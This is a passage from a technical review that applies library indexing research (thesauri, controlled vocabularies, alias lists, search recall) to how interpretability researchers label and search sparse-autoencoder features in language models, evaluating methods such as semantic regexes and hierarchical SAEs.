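5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f, and average this over the neighbours.

Suppose feature f activates on plural nouns in algebra and feature g on plural nouns for people. The judge might be shown the texts "The roots are real" and "The nurses are tired". The label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either sentence, while "plural nouns in algebra" fits only the first.

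According to McCann, a label that fits both features should score about 0.5, which is true if the judge guesses. But the formula as written gives no credit for ties, so a judge that gave both sentences exactly 90% every time would produce a score of 0. Giving half credit for ties would fix this.

With the suggested settings of eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge rates 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score. That estimate seems too high, because a detection test also uses many texts; Korznikov and colleagues used 100 per feature.

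Choosing the neighbours is a more serious difficulty. If the search covers several layers, the closest neighbour may be a feature that tracks the same pattern one layer later. The few texts that separate the two could be borderline cases, so even a very good label might score close to 0.5. Taking neighbours only from the same dictionary would avoid part of this problem. McCann describes the method but doesn't try it on any labels, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

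McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This is a poor way to judge a label, because the score would drop whenever someone gave another feature the same label, even though the original feature and its label hadn't changed. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by writing "the plural form of nouns" instead.

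### Qualifiers and separate fields

Indexers have long used qualifiers and subheadings to divide terms that cover too much. A qualifier separates two meanings of a word, as in "cranes (birds)" and "cranes (machines)". A subheading names one aspect of a subject, as in MEDLINE's "Lung/abnormalities". The features labelled "plural nouns" share a subject but differ in context or function, so their labels need something closer to a subheading.

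The researchers who labelled those features had already written some suitable additions in their notes. The notes on individual plural-noun features include "algebra contexts", "multiple languages" and "any syntactic position", and some mention that the feature predicts "are" or "were". But the notes are optional, and most features have none. They are also stored in a separate field, so a program that copies only the label will lose them.

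Adding a term to a label helps only if it divides the group of features that share the label. Spärck Jones gives an example from a collection of 200 documents on aerodynamics, where the word stems "bound", "layer" and "flow" occurred in 73, 62 and 144 documents. If the three were independent, about 16 documents would contain them all, but 50 did, presumably because many were about the flow in boundary layers. Together the stems supply 2 bits of information, although their separate weights add up to 3.6. Similarly, adding "in English text" to "plural nouns" would supply very little if nearly all the features in the group activated on English.

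Recording each feature's layer and component should help more. The 101 features labelled "Plural nouns" are spread across 18 combinations of layer and component. If they were spread evenly, recording the combination would add 4.17 bits of information and leave five or six candidates. The real spread is probably less even, which would make the gain smaller. Recording the layer and component requires no judgement and takes almost no effort, but it shows only where the feature is in the model.

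A separate field for a feature's role can distinguish features that share a label. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) names features of Pythia-70M by layer, component and index, and marks some with the grammatical number they represent. Two of these, "+singular 2:attn:1119" and "+plural 2:attn:4007", are from the attention component of layer 2 and compete to promote or inhibit a later feature that selects plural verbs. If both were labeled "grammatical number", a reader would not know that they work against each other.

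A label doesn't have to identify a feature if something else does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) identifies each feature by its model, SAE and index, and uses the label only as a short aid to interpretation. Readers then know which feature a claim refers to, but they can't tell from the label and index alone how it differs from the other hundred features with the same label.

An explainer needs evidence about those differences to write a useful qualifier. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer ten activating and ten non-activating documents and asks for a property that only the activating ones have, with a short label and a longer description in separate fields. If the non-activating documents were ones that activate other features with the same draft label, the explainer could see what sets the feature apart. A first round could quickly label every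 feature, and a second could compare the features within each large group that shares a label.

More detailed labels are likely to be somewhat less consistent, just as subheadings made indexing less consistent in MEDLINE. Labellers who agree on "plural nouns" may disagree about whether the context is algebra or science in general, unless they have a fixed list of contexts or a structured format for the label.

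### When features should share a label

Libraries expect many books to share a subject heading, because the heading groups books on the same subject while the call number identifies each one. Spärck Jones tested what happened when searches ignored the most frequent terms. In the information science collection, the highest recall a search could reach fell from 75% to 25%. Frequent terms brought in many irrelevant documents, but searchers also needed them to find many of the relevant ones. Similarly, banning "plural nouns" as a label would make it harder to find all the features that respond to plurals.

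In an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it was enough to know which group a feature belonged to. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They then examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit in Pythia-70M, judged that 55 were irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy in predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy in predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Many features in the circuit detected gendered names or pronouns. The researchers had to know whether each feature was relevant to profession, but not how one feature for female names differed from another.

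Shared names also make large circuits readable. The same researchers summarised a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma with a few groups, such as "noun number detectors" and "verb form discriminators". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a language model for this grouping. The model writes a one-sentence caption for each feature and clusters features with similar meanings or grammatical roles. Each feature has its own identifier in the input, so a researcher can trace a cluster back to its members.

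A group name works best alongside a more exact description. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model sorts features into four to eight themes and gives each a name of two to five words. It must also describe each theme in three to five sentences, using words and phrases specific enough for a monitor to tell two classes of text apart. It may not put features that point to opposite classes in the same theme. The two competing features in Pythia show why this rule is useful. A researcher summarising a circuit could reasonably put both under "grammatical number", but strengthening the whole group would push Pythia's choice of verb in both directions at once.

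## Does a controlled vocabulary make labels more consistent?

A controlled vocabulary makes labels more consistent when it leaves the labeller fewer choices. Librarians often add definitions and related terms to a vocabulary, but these additions have improved agreement less and sometimes seem to lower it. For features, the main evidence comes from a structured language called semantic regexes. An explainer using this language produced exactly the same label again about a third of the time, much more often than explainers writing free text. But its labels were the shortest in the comparison and scored lower than the best free-text labels on most tests.

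### What a thesaurus record contains

A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records how its terms are related. This is a shortened version of the MeSH record for heart attacks:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | Myocardial Infarction |
| Entry terms | Heart Attack; Myocardial Infarct; Cardiovascular Stroke |
| Scope note | Death of heart muscle caused by a blocked blood supply to the heart |
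| Broader terms | Myocardial Ischemia; Infarction |
| Narrower terms | Anterior Wall Myocardial Infarction; ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction; others |
| Permitted subheadings | Diagnosis; drug therapy; mortality; others |

An indexer who looks up "heart attack" finds the preferred term and no longer has to choose between synonyms. The scope note helps with borderline cases. In angina, for example, the heart muscle is short of blood but doesn't die, so this heading doesn't apply. The narrower terms show whether a more exact heading exists. The heading has two broader terms because a heart attack is both a disorder of the heart's blood supply and a kind of tissue death. The library also decides which subheadings can follow each heading, because a subheading like "mortality" makes sense after a disease but not after an organ.

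Many thesauri also list related terms that are neither broader nor narrower. In a Spanish thesaurus that Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built, the terms related to "access to information" include "dissemination of information" and "sources of information". Entry terms reduce the indexer's choices but related terms suggest new ones, so a thesaurus could raise or lower consistency, depending on which effect is stronger.

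### Experiments with indexing aids

Slamecka and Jacoby, in *Effect of indexing aids on the reliability of indexers*, tested two kinds of indexing aid on chemical patents. Prescriptive lists, which fix the term to use, raised agreement between indexers, but an associative thesaurus, which offers related terms to consider, did not.

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva found something similar with three vocabularies for information science. They started with a plain list of 1,436 permitted terms and 1,019 synonyms. They then built a thesaurus from the list by adding broader, narrower and related terms, and made another version by adding a scope note to every permitted term. Fifty-four students and nine professionals, all new to these vocabularies, each indexed three abstracts with one of them. Average agreement by Hooper's measure, with half credit for partial matches, was:

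| Indexers | Plain list | Thesaurus | Thesaurus with scope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year students | 29.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| Fourth-year students | 39.5% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| Fifth-year students | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Average of the four groups | 39.5% | 27.7% | 29.8% |

The plain list's lead depends heavily on the professionals, and only three of them used each vocabulary. Students averaged about 34% agreement with the plain list, 32% with the thesaurus that had scope notes and 27% with the ordinary thesaurus. Agreement also varied widely between pairs. On one abstract, two second-year students using the plain list agreed completely, while another pair agreed on only 12%. Because each person used only one vocabulary, some of the differences in the table may come from the people rather than the vocabularies.

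Agreement among the professionals was much lower with scope notes. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest that the indexers may have been unfamiliar with the tool, or that the definitions led them to choose terms by their stated meaning instead of by habit. In the second case, the notes could have improved the indexing while lowering agreement.

An earlier experiment by Michèle Hudon, which Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva summarise, also found little benefit from definitions. Novice indexers who had definitions for every term were no more consistent overall than those with a standard thesaurus. When Hudon compared only the main term for each document, the group with definitions agreed more than the standard group on seven of twelve documents, and another group, with definitions but no relations between terms, did so on eight. If the vocabularies made no difference, a result of eight or more would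 still occur about 19% of the time.

These experiments compare one controlled vocabulary with another. *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) comes closer to comparing a controlled vocabulary with free text. HIVE is a program that reads a document and suggests terms from several vocabularies. In the study, 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals indexed scientific records in two tasks. In one, they wrote their own keywords without help. In the other, they judged which of the terms HIVE suggested were relevant. Those terms came from vocabularies for place names, general subjects and biology.

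In the full report of the study, White, Willis and Greenberg (2014), in *HIVEing*, give the increase in consistency as 22 percent by Rolling's measure and 25 percent by Hooper's. This could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, and the difference is large. The relation between the two measures helps to narrow the possibilities:

| Meaning of the increase | Hooper before and after | Rolling before and after |
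|---|---|---|
| Relative | About 11% to 14% | About 20% to 24% |
| Percentage points | About 39% to 64% | About 56% to 78% |

These are estimates. A relative increase would mean that agreement by Hooper's measure started at about 11%, a more plausible figure for free keywords than 39%. But people choosing from the same short list of suggestions could well reach 64%. Until someone checks the underlying figures, it is better not to quote "22" as a gain in percentage points.

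Participants who used the controlled vocabularies also received suggestions, so HIVE might have raised agreement just by showing everyone the same candidate terms. That would be useful in practice, but it could also lead everyone to the same wrong term. White and colleagues mention homographs, words with the same spelling and different meanings, as one difficulty.

### A structured language for feature labels

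*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to features. Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to describe patterns of characters, and a semantic regex also describes patterns of meaning. Boggust and colleagues developed the semantic regex language by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't yet express well.

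There are three basic components, called primitives, which a labeller can place in a context or join in a sequence:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in that area of meaning, such as "red" and "blue" |
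| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "A blue state", but not "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |

A vertical bar between two components means "or", and a question mark after a component makes it optional.

The explainer's instructions set out an order for choosing components. Suppose the activating texts include "sentenced to 30 years in prison", "ten months in prison" and "1 month behind bars", with the lengths of time marked. The explainer would build the label like this:

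1. Look for an exact phrase that the marked parts share. There is none, so a symbol won't work.
2. Look for different forms of one word. "Years" and "months" are different words, so a lexeme won't work either.
3. Look for a shared area of meaning. All the marked parts are lengths of time, which gives `[:field duration:]`.
4. Look for a shared topic. All the texts are about prison, so the label becomes `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`.

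The finished label fits "7 months of jail time" but not "spent four years living in California". A free-text label could make the same distinction, but only if the explainer happened to mention both the duration and the context. The instructions here require it to look for both.

A program can't apply most of these labels like ordinary regular expressions, because applying them requires deciding what counts as a duration or as a text about prison. Boggust and colleagues therefore used a language model to make these decisions, as in other labelling methods.

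### Are structured labels as accurate?

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two ways of writing free-text labels. One, called token-act-pair, gives the explainer five examples as lists of tokens with their activation strengths. The other, max-acts, is based on the method of Paulo and colleagues and gives it 20 examples with the activating tokens marked. The explainer for semantic regexes saw ten marked examples. GPT-4o mini wrote and judged all the labels, for 100 features per layer in one dictionary for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over the three dictionaries, the scores were:

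| Score | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The paper describes semantic regexes as on a par with free text. That is broadly fair for token-act-pair, but max-acts had a higher average than semantic regexes in 17 of the 18 comparisons (six scores in three dictionaries), all except clarity in the largest dictionary. In the paper's statistical test, which tolerates a shortfall of 5%, semantic regexes were no worse than free text in only five of the 18.

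The scores suggest that many of the labels were too narrow. Clarity, which tests whether new texts written from the label activate the feature, was almost the same as for max-acts. Purity, which falls when activating texts don't fit the label, was 16 points lower. A label such as `[:symbol fruit:]` could produce this result if the feature also activates on "Fruit" with a capital letter, since the language doesn't specify whether capitals matter. The judge may also have misinterpreted the notation, since it had only a short description of it. And max-acts had twice as many examples, so the structured language may not account for the whole gap.

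Boggust and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-4o, on 520 GPT-2 features, and semantic regexes still trailed max-acts by 12 points on purity and four on detection. The token-act-pair labels improved more than the regexes did and moved slightly ahead of them on detection, 0.83 to 0.82. If better models improve free-text labels more than semantic regexes, the regexes' relative accuracy may fall over time, although a model trained to write them might do better.

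All of these tests used non-activating texts drawn from other features rather than near misses. Near misses might favour the more exact labels, but that would need to be tested.

### What people understood from the labels

Boggust and colleagues tested whether 24 AI experts from their own organisation could predict a feature's behaviour from its label. Each expert saw three semantic regexes and three max-acts labels, all for different features. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation, so a high score means that the expert understood where the feature's pattern ends.

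Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes than with free-text labels on nine of the 12 features. One feature activates on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read a free-text label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" took it to mean any time in the evening. Another feature activates on phrases like "expected to", and its free-text label included the detail that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. A participant relied on that detail to write a phrase meant to narrowly miss the feature, but the phrase strongly activated it.

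Short labels could also mislead people. One feature activates on days of the week within sentences. Its short label, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many participants to write single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text label mentioned "specific events", and people who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

Only about six people saw each version of each label, so the results for individual features are uncertain. The researchers also chose features for which both labels were accurate, so the study shows how well people can use a good semantic regex but doesn't cover cases where the explainer fails to write one. The study also answers the objection that people would need special training to read a structured language. Participants had only a brief description and one example, and they asked more questions about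 the free-text labels.

### Why a third of the labels were identical

To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five random features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and labelled each one five times, using a different random sample of its activating texts each time. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-act-pair and 0.0% for max-acts.

This tests repeat labelling directly, but exact matching favours short labels. If each word independently had an 80% chance of being the same in a second label, a three-word label would be repeated word for word about 51% of the time and a 20-word label about 1% of the time. The methods rank in the same order by consistency as by brevity, with median label lengths of 41 characters for semantic regexes, 55 for token-act-pair and 139 for max-acts.

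Length could matter more than the difference between 41 and 55 characters suggests, because much of a semantic regex is fixed notation. In `[:symbol 54:]`, only two of the 13 characters are the explainer's own wording, although it also had to choose the type of component. Token-act-pair labels also came from five examples at a time rather than ten, and smaller samples vary more. The explainer's randomness setting doesn't account for the result. It was the same for semantic regexes and token-act-pair, and lower for max-acts, which should have made the max-acts labels more repeatable.

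Exact matching understates agreement for all three methods, and probably most for the longest labels. Long labels can easily differ in wording while describing the same pattern, so the max-acts labels may have agreed in meaning despite scoring 0.0%. Van der Ben and colleagues found that free-text labels kept similar meanings when the examples changed. Two different semantic regexes can also cover the same texts.

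The structure could still be making labels more consistent. To separate its effect from that of brevity, a researcher could give every explainer the same ten examples and limit free-text labels to, say, five words. A judge could then compare which texts the repeated labels cover, as well as count exact matches. The researcher should also sort the features by complexity. An explainer is much more likely to repeat `[:symbol on:]` than a label with a context and three components, so the 33.6% may come largely from features that respond to a single word.

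Semantic regexes also leave an important source of disagreement, because they fix the grammar of a label but let the explainer put any words inside each component. `[:field color:]` and `[:field hue:]` are both valid, just as the agricultural indexers could choose either "planting date" or "sowing date". Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that several valid labels can describe one feature, and suggest rules like programmers' style guides. A thesaurus would go further by making "hue" an entry term for "color". With a thesaurus, researchers could also use Medelyan and Witten's measure, which gives credit for related terms.

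Even without a fixed vocabulary, the grammar lets researchers count properties of labels that are hard to count in free text. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 features per layer and found that labels in later layers had more components and used more fields, while single-component labels were more common in early layers. This fits other evidence that later layers represent more abstract patterns. To make a similar comparison with free-text labels, a researcher would first have to ask a model to rate how abstract each one was.

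### Choosing labels from a closed list

A researcher can remove the remaining freedom by making every label come from a fixed list. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for image networks, worked this way. The researchers assembled a collection of images in which people had marked where each of about 1,200 visual concepts appeared, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit in the network, the method found the image areas with the strongest activation and compared them with the areas marked for each concept:

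overlap = shared area / (activated area + marked area − shared area)

This is Hooper's measure applied to areas of an image instead of lists of terms. The unit received the label with the greatest overlap, if that overlap exceeded 4%. Repeat labelling with the same images, network and threshold would show perfect agreement. But a unit that detected something absent from the list could not get a correct label, however clear its pattern was.

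Closed lists are most promising where specialists have already agreed on the concepts. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) studied SAE features in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists have a large controlled vocabulary for what proteins do, the Gene Ontology, and databases already link many proteins to its terms. A researcher can therefore check which terms are unusually common among the proteins that activate a feature. For example, if 5% of all proteins have the term "DNA binding", one would expect to find it on two or three of 50 proteins by chance. If 30 of the 50 proteins that activate a feature have it, the term is a good candidate for the label.

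No explainer has to word the label, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. But a protein with a narrow Gene Ontology term also counts under the broader ones, so several terms at different levels may pass the test for one feature. Researchers need a rule for choosing among them, much as indexers need Lancaster's rule of specificity. The databases may also be incomplete, and a feature that picks out a real group of proteins could look meaningless because nobody has yet described what they have in common.

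No comparable list exists for ordinary text. MeSH would supply terms for features about diseases, but not for the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" or for one that promotes British spellings. A useful vocabulary would need terms for grammar, formatting and effects on the output as well as subjects. MEDLINE indexers agreed most on the short compulsory list of check tags, so a vocabulary for features might begin with a similar list. It could include language, whether the text is code, and whether the label describes input or output. This is an inference from indexing, and nobody seems to have tested it on features.

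A closed list hides what doesn't fit its terms. If the list has "animals" but no narrower term, an explainer must give that label to a feature for cats, a feature for insects and a feature for animal names used as insults. The labels may be perfectly consistent, but all three features will look alike. A safety auditor would lose the most information about unexpected features, since the list is least likely to have terms for them.

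The size of the list also limits how well labels distinguish features. Identifying one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, but a single label from a list of 1,200 can supply at most 10.2 bits. Even if every label were used equally often, about 14 features would share each one. Allowing two terms per feature would create roughly 720,000 pairs, but labellers would then have to agree on both terms, and evidence from MEDLINE subheadings suggests that agreement would fall.

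Researchers could limit these losses by combining listed terms with free text, as ZBW's indexers do. A feature's label might have a few fixed fields, a short free-text description and an option for "no suitable term". Frequent use of that option would show where the vocabulary needs more terms.

### Do broader and narrower terms fit features?

A thesaurus arranges its terms in hierarchies, and some features seem to form hierarchies too. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE with a built-in hierarchy. Each general feature, or parent, has its own small SAE with more specific features, its children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. In this design, the activation for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a smaller direction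 for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

Muchane and colleagues trained the SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. One parent feature activates on words about marriage in several languages and has child features for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another represents the San Francisco Bay Area and has a child feature for Stanford. The SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard SAE, and its features differed less between translations of the same sentence.

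These hierarchies are looser than those in a standard thesaurus, where a narrower term must be a kind, a part or an instance of the broader one. Stanford qualifies as a part of the Bay Area, but divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so a thesaurus would list marriage and divorce as related terms. A parent feature for airports has child features for US airports, the size of airports and the token "airport", but only the first is clearly narrower in the thesaurus sense. An explainer told to label each child as a type of its parent would mislabel many of them.

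Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six SAE designs on image models. For most designs, they built the hierarchy after training by checking how often one feature was active when another was:

P(parent active | child active)

A high value suggests that the second feature is a narrower version of the first. They then tested whether children were more specific than their parents, whether the children of one parent resembled each other, and whether the strengths of parents and children rose together.

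Features in a standard SAE formed sensible groups, but the hierarchies were shallow. For the image model CLIP, only about 80 of the 2,120 features in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. One design, trained to rebuild activations under several limits on the number of active features, produced deeper hierarchies, with about 1,150 of 3,340 features at the third level or deeper. In one example, birds included chickens, which included roosters, hens and eggs.

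Other groups show why a person should check the relation before recording it as "broader" or "narrower". The bird group also contained angels, presumably because of their wings. A feature for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it, because CLIP learned from captions that use one word for different things. A thesaurus would separate these meanings with qualifiers. On images, Muchane and colleagues' design did worst on meaning. Its children were no more specific than their parents, and many had no clear interpretation. This doesn't contradict the examples from text, but Muchane and colleagues didn't measure whether children in text were generally more specific than their parents.

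A further problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. A feature for birds might not activate on pictures of chickens because the chicken feature activates instead. Muchane and colleagues' design reduced absorption in a test with features for the first letter of a word. Grandien and colleagues found that a milder form persisted, in which both features were active but the general one was often weaker when the specific one was stronger.

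Indexers do something similar on purpose. Under the rule of specificity, an article about heart attacks gets the heading "Myocardial Infarction" but not also the broader "Myocardial Ischemia". The thesaurus records the relation between the two headings, so this causes no confusion. Exclusions in features usually go unrecorded. The label "birds" would be too broad for a feature that doesn't activate on chickens, but an explainer given only activating texts can't detect this. A scope note could state the exception and name the feature that covers it, for example "birds, except chickens; see feature 4,127". To write one, the explainer would need texts about birds that don't activate the feature and a record of which other features are active on those texts.

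## Can a searcher find the right feature by its label?

A searcher can find a feature by its label if the label mentions what the searcher wants and the search system can match the searcher's wording to the label's. Studies of how people name things show that the wording will usually differ. Software that compares meanings can overcome much of this difference, but it can't match a search to something the label leaves out. Searching with example texts avoids labels altogether, and in the closest available comparison it picked better features. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the relevant features a label search finds.

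### Why one name is seldom enough

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examines the words that people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In all five, two people favoured the same word for an object less than 20% of the time.

This explains why a system with one name per object fails so often. If a share pᵢ of people use word i for an object, the chance that two people use the same word is:

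A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A is the probability that two people choose the same word for an object. If one is the designer who names the object and the other is a user looking for it, the user's first word fails more than 80% of the time when A is below 20%. Furnas and colleagues simulated naming by designers and found failure rates of 80–90% in many common situations. Choosing the most popular word instead of the designer's favourite helps, but the share of people who use that word can't exceed the square root of A, which is about 45% when A is 20%.

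Their solution was unlimited aliasing, in which the system accepts every word people use for the object. Suppose 30% of searchers call a feature "flattery", 20% "sycophancy", 10% "praise" and 10% "compliments", while the other 30% use thirty different words, each chosen by 1% of searchers. These invented figures give an A of 15.3%.

| Names the system accepts | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|
| One designer's own word | 15.3% on average |
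| The most popular word | 30% |
| The four most popular words | 70% |
| Every word that anyone uses | 100% |

Four aliases raise the success rate from 15.3% to 70%, a factor of about 4.6. Furnas and colleagues, as quoted by Durusau, report gains of three to five times from rich alias lists weighted by probability. Weights matter because one word can refer to several objects. "Praise" might also lead to a feature for hymns, and the weights determine which feature the system lists first.

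Librarians have found similar variety. *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access* (Bates, 1996) describes a 1954 study in which Lilley asked 340 library students to suggest subject headings for six books. The students produced an average of 62 different headings per book. The easiest book was *The Complete Dog Book*, for which the correct heading was "Dogs". Bates calculates that the most frequent heading for each book made up, on average, only 29% of the suggestions.

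Even experienced searchers often choose different terms for the same request. Bates also reports a 1988 study by Saracevic and Kantor in which pairs of experienced searchers worked on the same real requests. The two searches were identical in only 1.5% of 800 comparisons, and in 56% the searchers' terms overlapped by a quarter or less.

Small differences in wording can produce completely different search results. In an informal test, Bates used four queries to search for free speech online with a 1990s keyword-based web search engine, such as "free speech" with "cyberspace" and "First Amendment" with "Web". The first ten results of the four searches had no address in common. Modern search engines handle synonyms much better, but a plain keyword search of feature labels has the same weakness.

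### Separating description from access

Bates argues that designers wrongly assume the words that describe an item must also be the words people use to find it. An indexer has the document at hand and can describe it exactly, while a searcher is trying to describe something unknown, often with the first words that come to mind. Indexers also learn fine distinctions between terms, which makes their descriptions more precise but less like what an ordinary searcher would type.

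Bates proposes a central vocabulary, or hub, that links searchers' words to the terms in the records. The hub can work invisibly, or it can show searchers better terms to try. When a new name for a subject becomes popular, the library adds one link to the hub instead of changing 10,000 records. Thesaurus entry terms already make some of these links, but a hub can also include informal words and phrases that no indexer would use.

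A feature label has to be short and exact to be a good description, but a searcher benefits from many alternative wordings, including vague ones. A hub would ease this conflict. The label could stay "'bank' in the sense of a river's edge", while "riverside", "shore" and "waterside" would all lead to it. Labellers could then follow strict rules without making their labels harder to find.

When explainers describe the same feature differently, their labels could supply some of the aliases. Agreement may be a sign of reliability, as Kim and colleagues assumed, but different wordings also help a search system because each one gives searchers another way to find the feature. An alias still has to be true of the feature. If one explainer wrongly describes a river feature as being about finance, keeping that label as an alias will lead people searching for finance to the wrong feature.

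The searchers' own words would be a better source. A site could record what people type and which feature they eventually choose, then use the counts as weights. This is an inference from research on naming and indexing, and no published study appears to have built such a site for features.

### How missing terms add up

The share of relevant items a search finds falls quickly as the search requires more terms. One estimate is that three-term searches of PsycINFO would find about 25% of the relevant records. An often-copied calculation assumes that each of the three terms is independently present on half of the relevant items, so the search finds 12.5% of them (0.5³).

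The calculation appears in Stevens's *Automatic indexing* (1970), the enlarged edition of a report that the US National Bureau of Standards first issued in 1965. Stevens also describes John O'Connor's calculation for the opposite error. If indexers assign each of three terms wrongly as often as they assign it correctly, only one in eight of the items found in a search for all three should really have all three.

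Assuming that terms match independently makes the loss look somewhat worse than it is. Stevens reports 700 simulated searches of about 20 items, which several people had indexed from a list of fewer than 100 permitted terms. A search by one term had a 58.4% chance of finding an item that someone else had indexed. If matches were independent, a search requiring three terms to match would have a 19.9% chance (0.584³), but the simulated searches succeeded 26.4% of the time. Presumably some items were easier to index than others, so an indexer who matched the searcher on one term was more likely to match on the next.

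The same loss can affect searches for features. Suppose an auditor wants features that activate on medical questions, respond to Spanish and promote refusals. If each property appears in a relevant feature's label half the time, independently of the others, only one in eight of these features will have a label that includes all three. Most features are labeled with a single short phrase, so the real share could be lower.

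Searching for alternative words as well finds more of the relevant labels. If labellers choose each word as often as the searchers in the flattery example do, a search for "flattery" alone finds 30% of the relevant labels, and a search for "flattery" or "sycophancy" finds 50%. Bates describes professional searchers who saved long lists of alternatives for topics they searched often. A language model can now write such a list in seconds.

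### Searching labels by words or by meaning

A keyword search finds labels that contain the words in the query, so "feline" would miss "mentions of cats". Embedding search avoids this by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. If q is the list for the query and l is the list for a label, their similarity is:

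s = (q · l) / (|q| |l|)

This is cosine similarity, which researchers also use to compare the directions of features. The system calculates it for every label and shows the labels with the highest values.

Neuronpedia lets users search 50 million features and other directions this way. *Accessing Features*, a guide to the programming tools of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar function that returns ten features by default. Another function reorders a list of features to fit a query.

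Shared labels are a serious problem when result lists are short. If 101 features in one dictionary all had the label "plural nouns", the system would give them the same similarity to any query. Even if they all ranked above every other feature, a list of ten would include any particular one only about 10% of the time.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to testing label search, because it uses features to search for documents. The system finds the labels closest in meaning to a query, and a language model can then reorder them. The system scores each document by a weighted sum of the chosen features' activations. The researchers tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30–50 queries for each, and a language model judged which texts were relevant.

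The method generally matched or beat ordinary search methods. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a standard embedding search returned a text about repetitive loops, while the feature search returned a text that kept repeating a French phrase. One feature's label nearly matched the query, which made the feature easy to find. Results were slightly worse without the reordering step. They improved when the researchers relabelled the features using texts like those in the collection, which suggests the labels had been limiting the search.

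These results don't show how many relevant features the label search missed. If ten features respond to repetition, finding two of them may be enough to rank the documents well. But an auditor who wants to switch off every feature involved in a behaviour would need to find all ten.

### What comparing meanings can't recover

An embedding search can match "feline" with "cats", but it uses only the feature's label. If the label of the feature that activates on "progress" and promotes "whilst" mentions only progress, the search cannot identify the feature as relevant to British English.

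Such omissions may be common, because a feature's input and output descriptions usually differ in meaning. An embedding search might detect some of the links between them, such as the one between tourism and the names of destinations, but a feature whose label is only loosely related to the query could rank below many whose labels match the query directly.

A label that is too broad causes a similar loss. Someone looking for features related to the Dart programming language might not find the one that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions, because labels that mention other programming languages could rank higher. A more specific label would solve this, but better embeddings won't reliably do so.

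Some features have no label to search. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports existing labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in its dictionary. It suggests that the other 4,015 may lack labels because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. These are only about 6% of the dictionary, but a safety auditor may need them more than most of the others.

A search can also fail because the dictionary has no suitable feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model matched written requests to feature descriptions and used the chosen features to find images. One request was for a CT scan of an elderly patient's abdomen. One model's dictionary had no feature specific to abdominal CT, so the system chose features that mixed CT with MRI and returned images of the chest. Adding aliases couldn't have helped, and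 a searcher who saw only the labels might not have noticed the problem.

### Searching with example texts

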